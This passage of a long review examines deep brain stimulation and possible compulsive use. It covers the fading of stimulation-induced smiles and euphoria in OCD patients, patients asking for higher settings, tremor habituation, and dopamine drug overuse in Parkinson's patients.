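The dial made the outcome worse in at least one way, because it let her reach the amplitudes that caused the heart and neurological symptoms. Clinicians now set limits on patients' controllers, and such a limit would have kept her below those amplitudes. It might not have stopped her from using the device all day, since she already found the sensation worth having at 75 per cent. The people around her could more simply have kept the stimulator when she asked them to, but they gave it back. Her doctors also missed an early chance to act, since by the essay's account she told them about the erotic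 sensations shortly after the operation.

### How far one case goes

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that people never lose control of brain stimulation, even without a control group. This case is better documented than any of Heath's, with an account of the patient's home life as well as laboratory tests.

This case cannot show how often compulsive use happens. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many patients had a similar electrode and similar control of it, and whether anyone asked them about compulsive use. Even long studies of the same site may not have measured it. *Centromedian–Parafascicular and Somatosensory Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 40 pain patients with one electrode in the VPL or the nucleus beside it and another elsewhere in the thalamus. Of these, 33 went on to long-term stimulation and were followed for an average of more than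 five years. The study assessed outcomes with five pain scores, which would not necessarily change if a patient became as attached to her stimulator as this woman was.

io9 predicted that she would probably not remain an outlier as brain implants became common. Her case gives no support to that forecast, and none to the opposite one. It doesn't even show how her own use ended. According to *The Erotic Button*, no further information about her has appeared since 1986, so we don't know whether she eventually used the stimulator less, or whether her doctors switched it off.

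## The patient whose stimulation-induced smile disappeared (2006)

Doctors repeatedly tested a 34-year-old woman at one stimulation setting to see whether the effect weakened over time, which nobody did with the pain patient's erotic sensation. The woman had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals. She had been ill for ten years, feared contamination, and had not left her house for two. In *What's in a "Smile?"*, Okun, Bowers and colleagues (2004) describe how she responded when they stimulated her brain during surgery.

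### A half smile in the operating room

The surgeons placed an electrode on each side of her brain, in the region of the nucleus accumbens and the anterior limb of the internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres next to it. Stimulating either side consistently made her euphoric and made her smile with the opposite half of her face. Both effects ended when the current stopped.

According to another team's later summary of the case, the pulses lasted 210 microseconds, came 130 times a second, and produced the effect at 4 to 8 volts. *Long-term Habituation of the Smile Response with Deep Brain Stimulation* (Springer, Bowers and colleagues, 2006) gives a range of 2 to 6 volts and reports that the smile was gone at higher voltages.

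To measure the smile, the doctors filmed her and digitised ten stretches of video, each starting when the current came on. Software compared successive frames and added up the changes in each pixel's brightness on the left and right sides of her lower face. Okun and colleagues call the total "entropy", which here measures how much each side moved. They also mention similar smiles in patients in Cleveland and in Leuven, Belgium.

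### Gone by the third month

Springer and colleagues repeated the test over the following year, using blinded comparisons with the current on and off. The patient received continuous stimulation between tests. The current still produced smiles one and two months after surgery, but it produced none from month three to month twelve, even when the doctors left the device off for long periods before testing.

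Those periods with the stimulation off are the most informative part of the study. If the smile had only faded in the short term, it should have returned with the next change of setting, and going from no current to full current is about as large a change as the device can make. It should also have returned after a long break if continuous stimulation had already been giving her the whole effect, leaving a test on top of it nothing to add. She didn't smile when the current came back on, so the loss looks like habituation. She may instead have been recovering so slowly that even a long break was too short, but in practice that would be hard to tell from a permanent loss.

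### Nine patients who smiled

Two small series describe the same course. *Smile and laughter induction and intraoperative predictors of response* (2011), by Ihtsham Haq and colleagues, covers six patients with OCD whom the same group treated and followed for two years. Five smiled at least once during testing in surgery, and at higher voltages some of the smiles turned into natural laughter. According to Psychiatric News, the team concluded that the spot they stimulated may be part of a brain centre for smiling, laughter and euphoria. Smiles and laughter were rarer in the tests at one and two months and absent in later ones. Since Springer's patient was very probably one of the six, the series adds at most four new people who smiled and then stopped.

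An independent team in Taiwan tested four more patients at least two weeks after surgery. They tried four voltages, from 2 to 8 volts, at each of the four contacts on both sides of the brain. Neither the patient nor the psychiatrist rating the response knew the setting. Each patient smiled or laughed in 4 to 18 of their 32 tests. At the second-deepest contact, the average euphoria rating rose from zero at 2 volts to 5.25 out of 10 at 8 volts. At first, the same contact and voltage reliably brought the smile back, but over several months they stopped doing so. The team reports that the immediate effects of stimulation were either transient or had habituated within six months.

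That makes nine people who smiled, from two teams. The agreement is impressive for so small a number, but doctors chose the voltage in all these tests. A patient who controlled the voltage might have raised it as the effect shrank, or might have lost interest in adjusting it.

### The treatment went on working

The smile faded within a few months, but these patients remained better than before surgery, so their improvement did not depend on it. In the Taiwanese group, the average score on the standard OCD scale, which runs from 0 to 40, fell from 36.3 before surgery to 24.3 at 15 months. Depression scores also fell by about a third. Results varied widely, with one patient's OCD score falling by 59 per cent and another's by only 8.

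Switching on the current can change mood and energy at once, while OCD symptoms may take months to improve, according to *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, a study of OCD patients.

Discover's *more on deep brain stimulation for ocd* describes a trial with six patients, probably the same six that Haq's group followed. One of them responded very well, then suddenly relapsed after about a year. The battery had worn out, and nobody knew until the symptoms returned, so expectation cannot explain the relapse. The patient recovered with a new battery. At least in this person, stimulation was still helping many months after it had stopped producing smiles in the tests. But another patient, treated elsewhere, remained almost free of symptoms for a year after the battery had run down unnoticed.

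The early laughter may help predict who will benefit. Among the six patients, those who laughed in a larger share of the tests in surgery had a greater reduction in OCD symptoms two years later (p = 0.034). But Haq and colleagues examined several such correlations, and the others, including those for smiles, were not significant. With only six patients, one unusual case could create or eliminate this correlation. The Taiwanese results were in the same direction but were not significant either.

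### Why did the smile go?

Healing around the electrode is a poor explanation for the smile's disappearance. Inserting an electrode causes a small brain injury that can temporarily change symptoms. In recordings from implanted patients, Feldmann, Soriano and colleagues found in *electrophysiological changes in the acute phase after deep brain stimulation surgery* that this effect settled towards the end of the first month, but the smile was still there at month two.

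Scar tissue fits the timing better. It raises the electrical resistance (impedance) around the electrode over the first weeks, and the resistance levels off at roughly three to six months. When a device holds the voltage fixed, higher resistance reduces the current. For example, if the resistance rose from 1,000 to 1,300 ohms, a 4-volt pulse would deliver 3.1 milliamperes instead of 4.

But the woman had originally smiled over a wide range of voltages. If that range was 2 to 6 volts, the resistance would have had to triple before 6 volts delivered less current than 2 volts had at the start. If it was 4 to 8 volts, the other reported range, the resistance would have had to double. Scarring could therefore have weakened the smile or raised the voltage needed to produce it, but is unlikely to have abolished the smile if the later tests covered the same range.

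A change in the test settings could also make a smile seem to vanish. Contacts a few millimetres apart gave different responses, and her smile disappeared if the voltage was too high. Settings could plausibly explain the loss in one patient, but they are a less likely explanation for nine, because two teams would have had to miss the right setting in every patient who had once smiled.

The laughter and euphoria may have faded partly because the sensation was no longer new. An unexpected burst of joy during brain surgery must be very surprising, and people laugh less at a joke they have heard before. In *Deep brain stimulation in the internal capsule and nucleus accumbens region*, Okun, Mann and colleagues (2006) tested ten electrodes and found no significant responses to sham stimulation, in which the patient gets no current. That rules out expectation as the main cause of the early smiles,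 but a real sensation can also lose its novelty. The half smile is better evidence against this explanation, because a pleasantly surprised person normally smiles with both sides of the face, whereas this woman's smile switched sides with the current.

The remaining explanation, which Springer and colleagues favour, is that months of stimulation altered the brain circuit's chemistry or connections. This would explain why time off did not restore the smile. It is also compatible with the OCD treatment continuing to work, since the pathways behind the two effects need not change together. But nobody observed such a change, and this explanation is the most plausible mainly because the others fit less well.

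It is also unclear what would have caused the smile to disappear, because both time since surgery and accumulated stimulation increased from one test to the next. In the trial that Discover describes, three of the six patients had their devices switched on 30 days later than the rest. If accumulated stimulation makes the smile fade, the later group should have kept theirs about a month longer, though with three patients in each group, this comparison would give only weak evidence.

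### The same dispute in tremor patients

Doctors have argued about habituation for much longer in essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake during movement. The usual stimulation target is the ventral intermediate nucleus (VIM) of the thalamus. Doctors still disagree about habituation in this disorder, even though they have hundreds of patients and a symptom that an observer can score.

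Habituation is hard to identify largely because tremor gets worse with age whether or not the patient has an electrode. Peters and Tisch (2021), in *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes*, explain that researchers try to separate the two effects by scoring the tremor with the device off and on, then repeating both measurements years later. An invented patient illustrates the method, with higher scores meaning worse tremor.

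| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the device off | 50 | 60 |
| Score with the device on | 20 | 35 |
| Effect of stimulation (difference) | 30 | 25 |

With the device on, this patient is 15 points worse than in year 1. The disease accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 5 are due to stimulation losing a sixth of its original effect.

Peters and Tisch found seven long-term studies that allowed this calculation. In six of them, the effect of stimulation had shrunk by 4 to 42 per cent. Peters and Tisch could not establish whether most of these losses were statistically significant. In five of the studies, 24 to 59 per cent of patients had dropped out or been excluded. Patients often left because their tremor was getting worse, which would make the loss look smaller than it was.

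Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. Favilla and colleagues followed 28 patients and attributed most of their worsening to the disease. Peters and Tisch used that study's figures to calculate that patients with electrodes on both sides had lost 41 per cent of the effect between month 6 and month 36, while those with one electrode had lost 4 per cent. A pooled analysis, *Loss of long-term benefit from VIM-DBS in essential tremor*, found that the loss of benefit was significantly larger than the progress of the disease for hand function and daily activities, but not for the total tremor score or the motor score.

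Estimates of how many patients are affected vary just as widely. *Rebound Tremor Frequency as a Potential Diagnostic Marker for Delayed Therapy Escape* puts the share at up to 30 to 40 per cent and notes that the phenomenon has no agreed definition. *Management of essential tremor deep brain stimulation-induced side effects* cites one study that found it in 73 per cent of patients, and another in which people without electrodes worsened about as much as those with them. Kiselev and Babchenko (2026), in *Rescue Thalamotomy for Habituation to Deep Brain Stimulation in Essential Tremor*, write that 4 to 42 per cent of patients progressively lose benefit. They appear to have taken the range from Peters and Tisch, who use it for the share of the effect lost, not the share of patients who lose it.

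Tremor specialists also use "habituation" for a pattern closer to short-term fading. In a study by Barbe and colleagues, 21 patients agreed to follow-up after doctors optimised their settings. Their tremor improved at once, but the gain had gone ten weeks later in the 16 who completed the assessment. Some tremor patients respond better again after a few days with the device off, although Peters and Tisch say the improvement rarely lasts. The smile, by contrast, did not return even briefly after a break.

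In tremor research, worsening disease can be mistaken for habituation. This is less of a problem in the smile studies, because OCD does not progressively destroy the ability to smile. The patient's smile also disappeared completely, which is easier to detect than a decline of 4 or even 42 per cent. But a smile is only an outward sign of mood, whereas tremor is the symptom that tremor patients want treated.

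### Was the smile a good guide to mood?

During surgery, a smile was a fairly good sign of improved mood. Haq and colleagues found that mood rose with voltage at the sites where patients smiled. At sites without smiles, mood tended to fall as voltage rose, clearly on the left side of the brain and less certainly on the right.

However, one of the Taiwanese patients smiled or laughed without any euphoria at 6 and 8 volts on one contact, so the current may sometimes move the face directly. Doctors who stimulated the thalamus of a patient with multiple sclerosis also saw a smile begin on one side, with euphoria following as it spread. They speculated that they had activated fibres leading to the facial nerve. If the woman's half smile came partly from such fibres, the pathway to her face could have stopped responding while the current continued to affect how she felt.

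Later events in the same group of patients suggest that stimulation still had some effect on mood. Haq, Foote and colleagues describe a young woman with electrodes in this region who later had a manic episode, which they count as a side effect of stimulation. Some OCD patients also feel a brief high whenever a doctor changes their settings. Software that tracks the lower face would detect neither unless the patient smiled during the test.

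## Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who wanted their raised mood to last

Some OCD patients liked how stimulation affected their mood and asked their doctors for more of it. The best known is a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder, whose surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier. His neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, and two colleagues described the case in 2012. The science writer Lone Frank retells it in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a book extract published in Nautilus.

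### A man who wanted to be a little happier

Stimulation had relieved the man's symptoms fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen to have his battery replaced, Synofzik looked for the best setting by trying amplitudes from 1 to 5 volts and asking him each time to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10.

| Amplitude | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
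| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | Ecstasy, almost out of control | 7 |

At 4 volts, the patient smiled hugely and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he called it "fantastic but a bit too much". The two men settled on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer.

The next day, as he was about to leave, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for mood to rise and fall. The man accepted this, went home with the voltage set at 3 volts and agreed to come for regular check-ups, but he soon stopped coming. Frank wonders whether he found a more obliging doctor. He may instead have stopped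 because he was content, or because he was fed up with the hospital.

He did not want the maximum. He had disliked 5 volts the day before, and his wish to be "a little happier" than he was at 3 volts suggests a setting of up to 4. His anxiety ratings explain why he would stop there. They fell from 8 to zero as the voltage rose, then jumped to 7 with one more volt, so the extra current would have undone most of his relief that day.

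That limit might not have stayed at 5 volts. The ratings come from one session, and Synofzik did not test whether 4 volts would still feel like a 10 after a month. If the man's brain had later responded a fifth less strongly, 5 volts would have felt as 4 volts had in Tübingen, and he would have had a reason to ask again.

Helen Mayberg, the neurologist who pioneered DBS for depression, told Frank that putting electrodes in the reward system would leave doctors with people "who demand more and more current". But she was predicting this from what is known about addiction, not reporting on patients, and she stimulates a different area and regards the reward system as the wrong target. Her rival Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, told Frank that he had never seen hypomania (a mild but noticeable state of raised mood and energy) in depressed patients stimulated in the medial forebrain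 bundle. Most of Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats had their electrodes in that tract. Schläpfer said that too much current made his patients feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. He was also defending his own method, but he was describing patients he had treated.

### Two good days after each change

The German man made his request a day after a change of settings, when many patients may feel unusually well. The best evidence for this is *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015), which reports interviews with 18 patients at a hospital in Amsterdam who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Seven described hypomanic phases that lasted about two days after a change of settings, usually a rise in voltage. Most enjoyed these days and wished they had lasted longer, but two found their energy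 and high spirits a bit "too much".

One woman in the study came home after an adjustment and cleaned the whole house in a day, which she would normally have been too frightened to do. Another patient had learned to warn colleagues after a change of settings that blunt or witty remarks might follow. That patient evidently expected each adjustment to lift their mood again.

The seven patients don't reliably show how common these phases are, because De Haan and colleagues chose patients for the variety of their experiences, and therapists recommended some because they expressed themselves well. Small trials suggest something similar, though. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, lists hypomania in three of eight patients in one study, transient hypomanic complaints in four of eight in another, and hypomanic episodes in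 two of four in a third. The review counts these as complications of stimulation, which doesn't show whether the patients were sorry when the episodes ended, so the interviews are more useful here despite their loose sampling.

The two-day phases look like short-term fading, not habituation, because the next change of settings could lift patients' mood again, whereas the smile of Springer's patient did not return. But the evidence is patients' memories, and nobody rated their mood daily at a fixed setting. Some phases may also have ended because a doctor turned the device down. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from December 2025, describes hypomania as usually transient and, in some cases, reversible by changing the settings.

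A patient who could change the voltage freely could raise it to bring back a good mood. Suppose someone starts at 3 volts and adds 0.2 volts whenever the lift fades, which is every two days. After 38 increases, or about eleven weeks, the voltage would pass 10.5, the upper limit in one American patient's treatment. With increases of half a volt, it would take a month. No increase would look reckless, because the previous one had worked until its effect wore off. Nobody has observed a patient doing this, and the patient might stop early if high voltages caused the anxiety that the German man felt at 5 volts.

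Another possibility is that the lift depends on the size of the change in voltage and hardly at all on the level reached. The patient could then get the same two days of raised mood by turning the voltage down and up again, without ever exceeding 4 volts, but might do so more and more often. The pain patient of 1986 may have done something similar over minutes instead of days.

A second pattern in the interviews could mislead patients who control their own voltage. Some people's symptoms improved for weeks and then they lost the whole benefit for weeks, even though their settings hadn't changed. If such a patient raised the voltage in a bad week, the increase would seem to have caused the next good week, which might have come anyway. The patient would then have little reason to lower the voltage, and a reason to raise it again in the next bad week.

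Patients who wished their high had lasted longer might have changed their minds if it had. Spiegel's radio report *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2019) describes Megan, an American with OCD who received her implant in 2013. When her doctors first reached 3 volts, she felt euphoria, which she compared to a great massage and perhaps a shot of bourbon. They left her at that setting and asked her to stay at a nearby hotel. On the first day she chatted easily with cashiers. She did not sleep the next day, and the following morning her mind raced and she felt a need to push her hands and legs against the floor and wall. Her doctors called it a submanic episode and switched the device off. Even so, she felt deflated and feared that she would never feel that good again.

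### Happy, but with the same compulsions

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2013) discusses a young Dutch woman whose psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, had described her in a newspaper interview. At certain settings she suddenly felt very happy, though her OCD did not change. She asked Denys to keep those settings because she finally felt well. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

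She asked to keep what she had and, unlike the German man, did not ask for a higher setting. DBS lifted her mood without improving her compulsions, so relief from OCD cannot have caused the good mood. In the smile studies, by contrast, the improvement in OCD outlasted the smile.

It is unclear how long her happiness would have lasted. It came on suddenly with particular settings, much like the two-day phases that de Haan and colleagues later heard about at Denys's hospital. If it was one of those phases, it would have passed within a week with the settings unchanged. Leaving the device alone for that long would have shown whether the improvement was lasting or a brief high, but Denys's decision ended the test.

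Schermer thinks Denys was justified, because a pleasant feeling is not the same as a life that is going well, and the woman's compulsions presumably limited her as much as before. But Schermer allows that a well-informed patient might reasonably judge her life better with the stimulation than without it. De Haan and colleagues, who included Denys, later gave some support to that exception. Some of their patients said their lives had become much more liveable even though their OCD scores had hardly changed, and for some of them this made the difference between being suicidal or not.

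Another difficulty is that the current might produce the wish to continue it. Schermer would accept the wish as the patient's own if the patient understood where her new outlook came from and approved of it, and would find it reassuring if the patient approved with the device off as well as on. Comparing the two states would also help explain why people seek stimulation. If the wish disappears as soon as the current stops, it is probably part of the stimulated state. If it persists, it must have another cause, such as a memory of pleasure or a dislike of the alternative. The Dutch woman and the German man made their requests with the current on, while Megan missed her euphoria with the device off.

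### When the current stops

Mood can fall within moments of stimulation being switched off. Nautilus describes Mayberg's first depression patient, who had an electrode in a small area of cortex near the base of the brain. During surgery in 2003, the team raised the stimulation at one contact to 6 volts without telling her, and she asked whether they were doing something. She said she felt a great calm, like finding the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished when they turned the current off.

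Something similar happened to Megan in a programming session about five years after her operation. Her doctor had turned the voltage up, then decided to lower it slightly because he was worried about mania. The device went off for a moment while he reconfigured it. She began to cry, said she did not feel good at all and begged him not to do it. Dread may have contributed to her distress, since he had just warned her that he might turn the voltage down, but she evidently felt more than the small reduction he had intended.

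*Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man whose doctors switched on his stimulator at 2 volts in February 2011 and had raised it to 4.5 volts by July. His depression improved immediately after surgery, but his OCD improved steadily only later, as the voltage rose. When the battery began to run low in December, he became anxious and switched the device off to save charge. He relapsed completely within 24 hours, then recovered when he switched it back on.

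Patients whose OCD has not improved can also come to depend on stimulation. De Haan and colleagues report that some of these patients felt even worse with the device off than they had before treatment, and that this effect did not seem to disappear over time. Such a patient might want to keep or increase the stimulation without enjoying it, to avoid a low that had not existed before the implant. A doctor who heard only the request could easily conclude that the patient liked the high.

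There is less evidence for relapse in depression. Khosravi (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, reports that symptoms returned in a small subset of patients after their batteries ran down and improved after the batteries were replaced. Khosravi also pooled controlled trials in depression and found no significant difference in improvement between real and sham stimulation. Expectation is therefore a serious possible cause of relapse whenever a patient knows that the battery is dead.

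The OCD patient who stayed well after his battery ran down unnoticed is probably the man in *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient*. His OCD score fell from 22 to 3 within three months of the planned start of stimulation. When a routine check revealed the dead battery three months later, he still scored 3, his mood was normal and he no longer drank alcohol. Expectation could explain why he stayed well, and so could a lasting change that no longer needed the current. But expectation cannot explain every relapse, because a patient in Discover's trial relapsed after a battery failed unnoticed.

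### Liking the state, asking for more, acting to get more

A person can like a raised mood without asking for more of it, and ask for more without doing anything to get it.

| Patient | Liked the state? | What they asked for | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| German man | Yes, up to 4 volts | To be a little happier | Stopped attending check-ups |
| Seven Amsterdam patients | Most did | No request reported, though most wished it had lasted | Nothing reported |
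| Denys's patient | Yes | To keep the same settings | Nothing reported |
| Megan | Yes, at first | Not to lose what she had | Makes each setting last |
| Man with the failing battery | Not reported | Nothing reported | Switched the device off to save charge |

The evidence for liking is strong, at least for the first minutes and days. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 people with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. One compared switching on the stimulation to being "very much in love all of a sudden", and another described going from negative to thriving in two minutes. Both described pleasure much more plainly than the pain patient of 1986 did in the clinic. One patient's words appear in both this study and de Haan and colleagues' later one, so the two groups overlap and together include fewer than 32 people.

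Only the German man clearly asked for a higher setting to improve his mood. He asked once and accepted the refusal. The reviews from 2025 and 2026 count cases of hypomania and relapse but describe no other patients like him. Such requests may be underreported, because a doctor who refuses one in a routine appointment has little reason to publish it.

A rising voltage is poor evidence that a patient asked for more stimulation. Khosravi notes that doctors treating depression usually raise the amplitude first when they want a better effect. The man with the failing battery went from 2 to 4.5 volts in five months because his psychiatrist was trying to control his OCD. His voltages alone would make it look as if he had kept seeking a stronger high.

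None of these patients is known to have acted to get more stimulation, but they had little opportunity because their doctors set the voltage. Frank guessed that the German man went to another doctor to get more, but the only evidence for this is his absence.

Two of the patients did limit their stimulation. The man with the failing battery switched his device off to make the charge last. Megan, by Spiegel's account, gets used to each new setting after about six months, and its benefits begin to wear off. By 2019, when she was still in her thirties, she had reached about 6 volts. Spiegel gives the limit as 10.5 volts, beyond which the current would begin to damage tissue. At her average rate of increase since the first 3-volt setting, she would reach that limit in seven or eight years, though broken wires and failing batteries make the rate very rough. The limit gives her a reason for restraint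 that a rat with unlimited current at its lever never had. She tries to stay at each setting for as long as she can, and has tolerated weaker benefits to keep some voltage in reserve.

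## Parkinson's patients: repeated switching, rising settings and drug overuse

In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, to improve movement rather than mood. But the nucleus is so small that current meant for its motor part can spread to a neighbouring part involved in motivation and emotion, as De la Casa-Fages and Grandas (2011) explain in *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*. Some patients feel euphoric. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Euphoria-inducing lead contacts*, studied euphoria that arose while doctors were programming these electrodes.

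Many of these patients can only switch their stimulator on or off. This control is meant for medical procedures, emergencies and battery checks, but at least one patient seems to have used it for another purpose.

### A man who switched his stimulator off and on

A 2006 letter to *Movement Disorders* by Morgan, diDonato and colleagues, *Self‐stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, apparently described a man who repeatedly switched his stimulator off and on to get a "morphine-like" sensation. That phrase comes from an AI-generated abstract of the letter, which also places the stimulation in the subthalamic nucleus. The abstract is a poor source for either detail because it mixes in other articles, on Parkinson's genetics and on patients who suddenly became productive artists. It also omits how often he switched the stimulator, who noticed and whether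 he stopped. Without that information, nobody could tell whether his use was escalating, let alone whether it had become runaway use.

If he did use the switch this way, the good feeling probably came from the start of stimulation rather than from the steady current. Otherwise he could have left the device on, as his doctors presumably wanted. The feeling may have surged when the current came on and then faded, like the two-day highs of the Amsterdam OCD patients but faster.

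He may also have enjoyed switching the device back on because it brought relief. With the current off, his symptoms would have returned, and perhaps his mood would have dropped. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas tried switching off stimulation in three patients, whose movement worsened intolerably within hours. A pause of only a minute or two would help to separate the explanations, because little discomfort would build up in that time.

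This kind of use would be easy to miss. A patient who switched the device off for five minutes in every half hour, 12 hours a day, would get 24 surges daily. His amplitude would never change, and he would receive two hours less stimulation than his doctors intended. Only a count of the switching would show that his use had risen. A cap on amplitude would not stop him, because he would never need more than the prescribed strength.

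### Two men whose settings kept rising

By contrast, *“Motor” DDS*, a conference abstract from London (Ciocca, Bocum and Tai, 2020), describes two men with subthalamic electrodes who needed more and more stimulation just to keep moving as well as before.

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 36 | 47 |
| Time before the benefit waned | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Period over which settings rose | 18 months | 12 months |
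| Rise in energy delivered, left side | 1,040% | 700% |
| Rise in energy delivered, right side | 516% | 407% |

The voltage probably rose by less than these percentages, because energy rises with the square of the voltage. If the doctors changed nothing else, they raised the voltage to between 2.3 and 3.4 times its starting level. They may also have made the pulses longer or more frequent.

The men's movement got worse and then improved after each reprogramming, which Ciocca and colleagues take as evidence that the benefit really did wane. Parkinson's disease normally worsens over years, so its progression is unlikely to explain a decline within three weeks. The better explanation is habituation, with doctors raising the settings to make up for it.

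These men wanted only to move normally, so their settings could have stopped rising if their response had stopped weakening. Someone who raises the settings for pleasure may have no such stopping point. The two can look the same in amplitude records, but a doctor could check the reason for each of these men's increases by examining how he moved.

Patients may also escalate their drug use to maintain a benefit. Stimulation usually lets doctors cut a patient's medication, but the first man's dose rose from the equivalent of 280 milligrams of levodopa to 775. Levodopa is the main Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine.

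Ciocca and colleagues call this a "motor" form of dopamine dysregulation syndrome, the compulsive overuse of dopamine drugs, and suggest that the brain's movement circuits had become sensitised. Both terms are a little misleading. Sensitisation usually means a growing response, but the same setting came to have less effect on these men, and neither showed the drug-seeking typical of the syndrome. Both had once gambled compulsively and stopped when doctors withdrew drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. This history may point to a shared vulnerability, but two unusual cases are not enough to establish one.

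### When patients overuse their dopamine drugs

Patients with the full syndrome take more levodopa, or inject more apomorphine (a fast-acting drug that mimics dopamine), than they need to control their movement. They take further doses while the last one is still working, and even when the drug is causing severe involuntary movements. Some hoard pills or visit several neurologists to collect prescriptions. The original diagnostic criteria also require damage to work or social life, low mood when the dose falls, and a duration of at least six months.

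The usual estimate is that 3 to 4 per cent of patients develop the syndrome. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas drew this figure from specialist Parkinson's centres and noted that nobody had done a large study of the general Parkinson's population. *Continuous Subcutaneous Apomorphine as a Temporary Bridging Therapy for Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome* (Binder, Hartig and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range, citing a 2009 review. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 to 5 per cent.

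Specialist centres may see more than their share of difficult patients, which would make the estimate too high. But patients also conceal this kind of behaviour. Eisinger, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues (2019), in *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, cite a study in which doctors had identified only a quarter of the Parkinson's patients with impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling and shopping.

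Researchers disagree about why these patients overuse their drugs. In the cases that De la Casa-Fages and Grandas reviewed, most patients who overused drugs after surgery did so to avoid anxiety and low mood, not for pleasure. If craving grows stronger just after a dose, as it may, avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because that is when patients should have the least to avoid. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge argue that these patients want the drug more than other Parkinson's patients do, without necessarily liking it more. Berridge gave much the same explanation for the 1986 pain patient.

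Pleasure may still matter at the start. Fleury and colleagues describe the only prospective study of patients whose mood swings with their medication. In that study, euphoria on the drug predicted addiction-like behaviour better than low mood off it did. The two findings are compatible if patients first take extra doses because they feel wonderful on them and later because they feel terrible without them. It is also easier for patients to tell a doctor who wants to cut the dose that they need the drug than that they enjoy it.

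### Does subthalamic stimulation end the overuse?

The syndrome often persists after subthalamic stimulation, even though the treatment typically lets doctors cut drug doses by 40 to 80 per cent. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas found nine published patients who improved or recovered after surgery. Five came from a series by Lim and colleagues, in which the other 12 of the 17 patients (71 per cent) stayed the same or got worse. The remaining four came from reports of one or two patients each. Lim's series is the better guide, because doctors are more likely to write up a striking recovery than a patient who carried on as before.

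At least seven patients seem to have developed the syndrome for the first time within a year of surgery. One, a 59-year-old man whose movement had improved, was still injecting himself with apomorphine four months after the operation to ward off anxiety, low mood and fear. He had not stopped four years later. A 47-year-old woman began taking levodopa compulsively, though her medication had been halved, because she felt "empty of energy". She was still overusing it five years after surgery.

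These cases don't show that stimulation caused the syndrome. A few patients would have developed it anyway, and De la Casa-Fages and Grandas could not test whether it would go away without stimulation because their patients couldn't bear to have the device off.

Larger comparisons exist for impulse control disorders in general. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a 2026 review, describes a 12-month study that found no significant long-term difference in severity between patients who had surgery and those who did not. The surgical patients improved early on, largely because they were taking less medication. If the same holds for dopamine dysregulation syndrome, stimulation helps mainly by allowing a smaller dose, and it can't help a patient who refuses to take less.

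The man who kept injecting apomorphine also shows that stimulation can restore movement without providing what a patient seeks from the drug. If stimulation had relieved his anxiety and fear as well as the drug did, he would have had much less reason to inject.

### Why patients escalate the drug more often than the current

Parkinson's disease itself does not protect people from runaway use, because some patients overuse dopamine drugs. All six of Binder and colleagues' patients overused their medication, and all had working subthalamic stimulators, on average for more than five years. Published reports describe many more patients like these than patients like Morgan's.

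That is weak evidence that stimulation is less habit-forming than medication, because patients usually can't adjust it as easily as they can take another pill. A patient can take tomorrow's levodopa tablets today but has to persuade a clinician to raise the voltage.

Most patients don't seem to resent this. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed 52 consecutive Parkinson's patients, nearly all with subthalamic electrodes, and asked how much control they wanted over their settings. The wish for control declined after surgery, although the researchers had predicted it would grow. Before the operation, 19 of the 39 patients with complete interviews gave reasons for wanting to be in charge of the settings, and six months after it, 12 did. The number who gave reasons for wanting no control beyond the on/off switch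 rose from 21 to 30. Some trusted the clinic to adjust the settings better, and others were afraid of hurting themselves or breaking the device.

This is some of the best evidence that ordinary patients have no strong unspoken desire for more current, because it comes from a consecutive series rather than from patients chosen for their unusual stories. But the patients only reported what they wanted, which may differ from what they would do if they controlled the settings. If stimulation were as easy to overuse as levodopa, only one or two of the 45 patients remaining at six months would be expected to develop a problem, too few to change the average rating much.

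The drug also reaches more of the brain than stimulation does. Early in Parkinson's, the dopamine neurons that serve movement die faster than those that serve reward. Fleury and colleagues explain that a dose large enough for the damaged motor circuits may therefore be too large for the healthier reward circuits. Subthalamic electrodes target the motor part of the nucleus, and many patients may feel no effect that they would want to repeat. If this explanation is right, the low rate of overuse would not apply to patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens.

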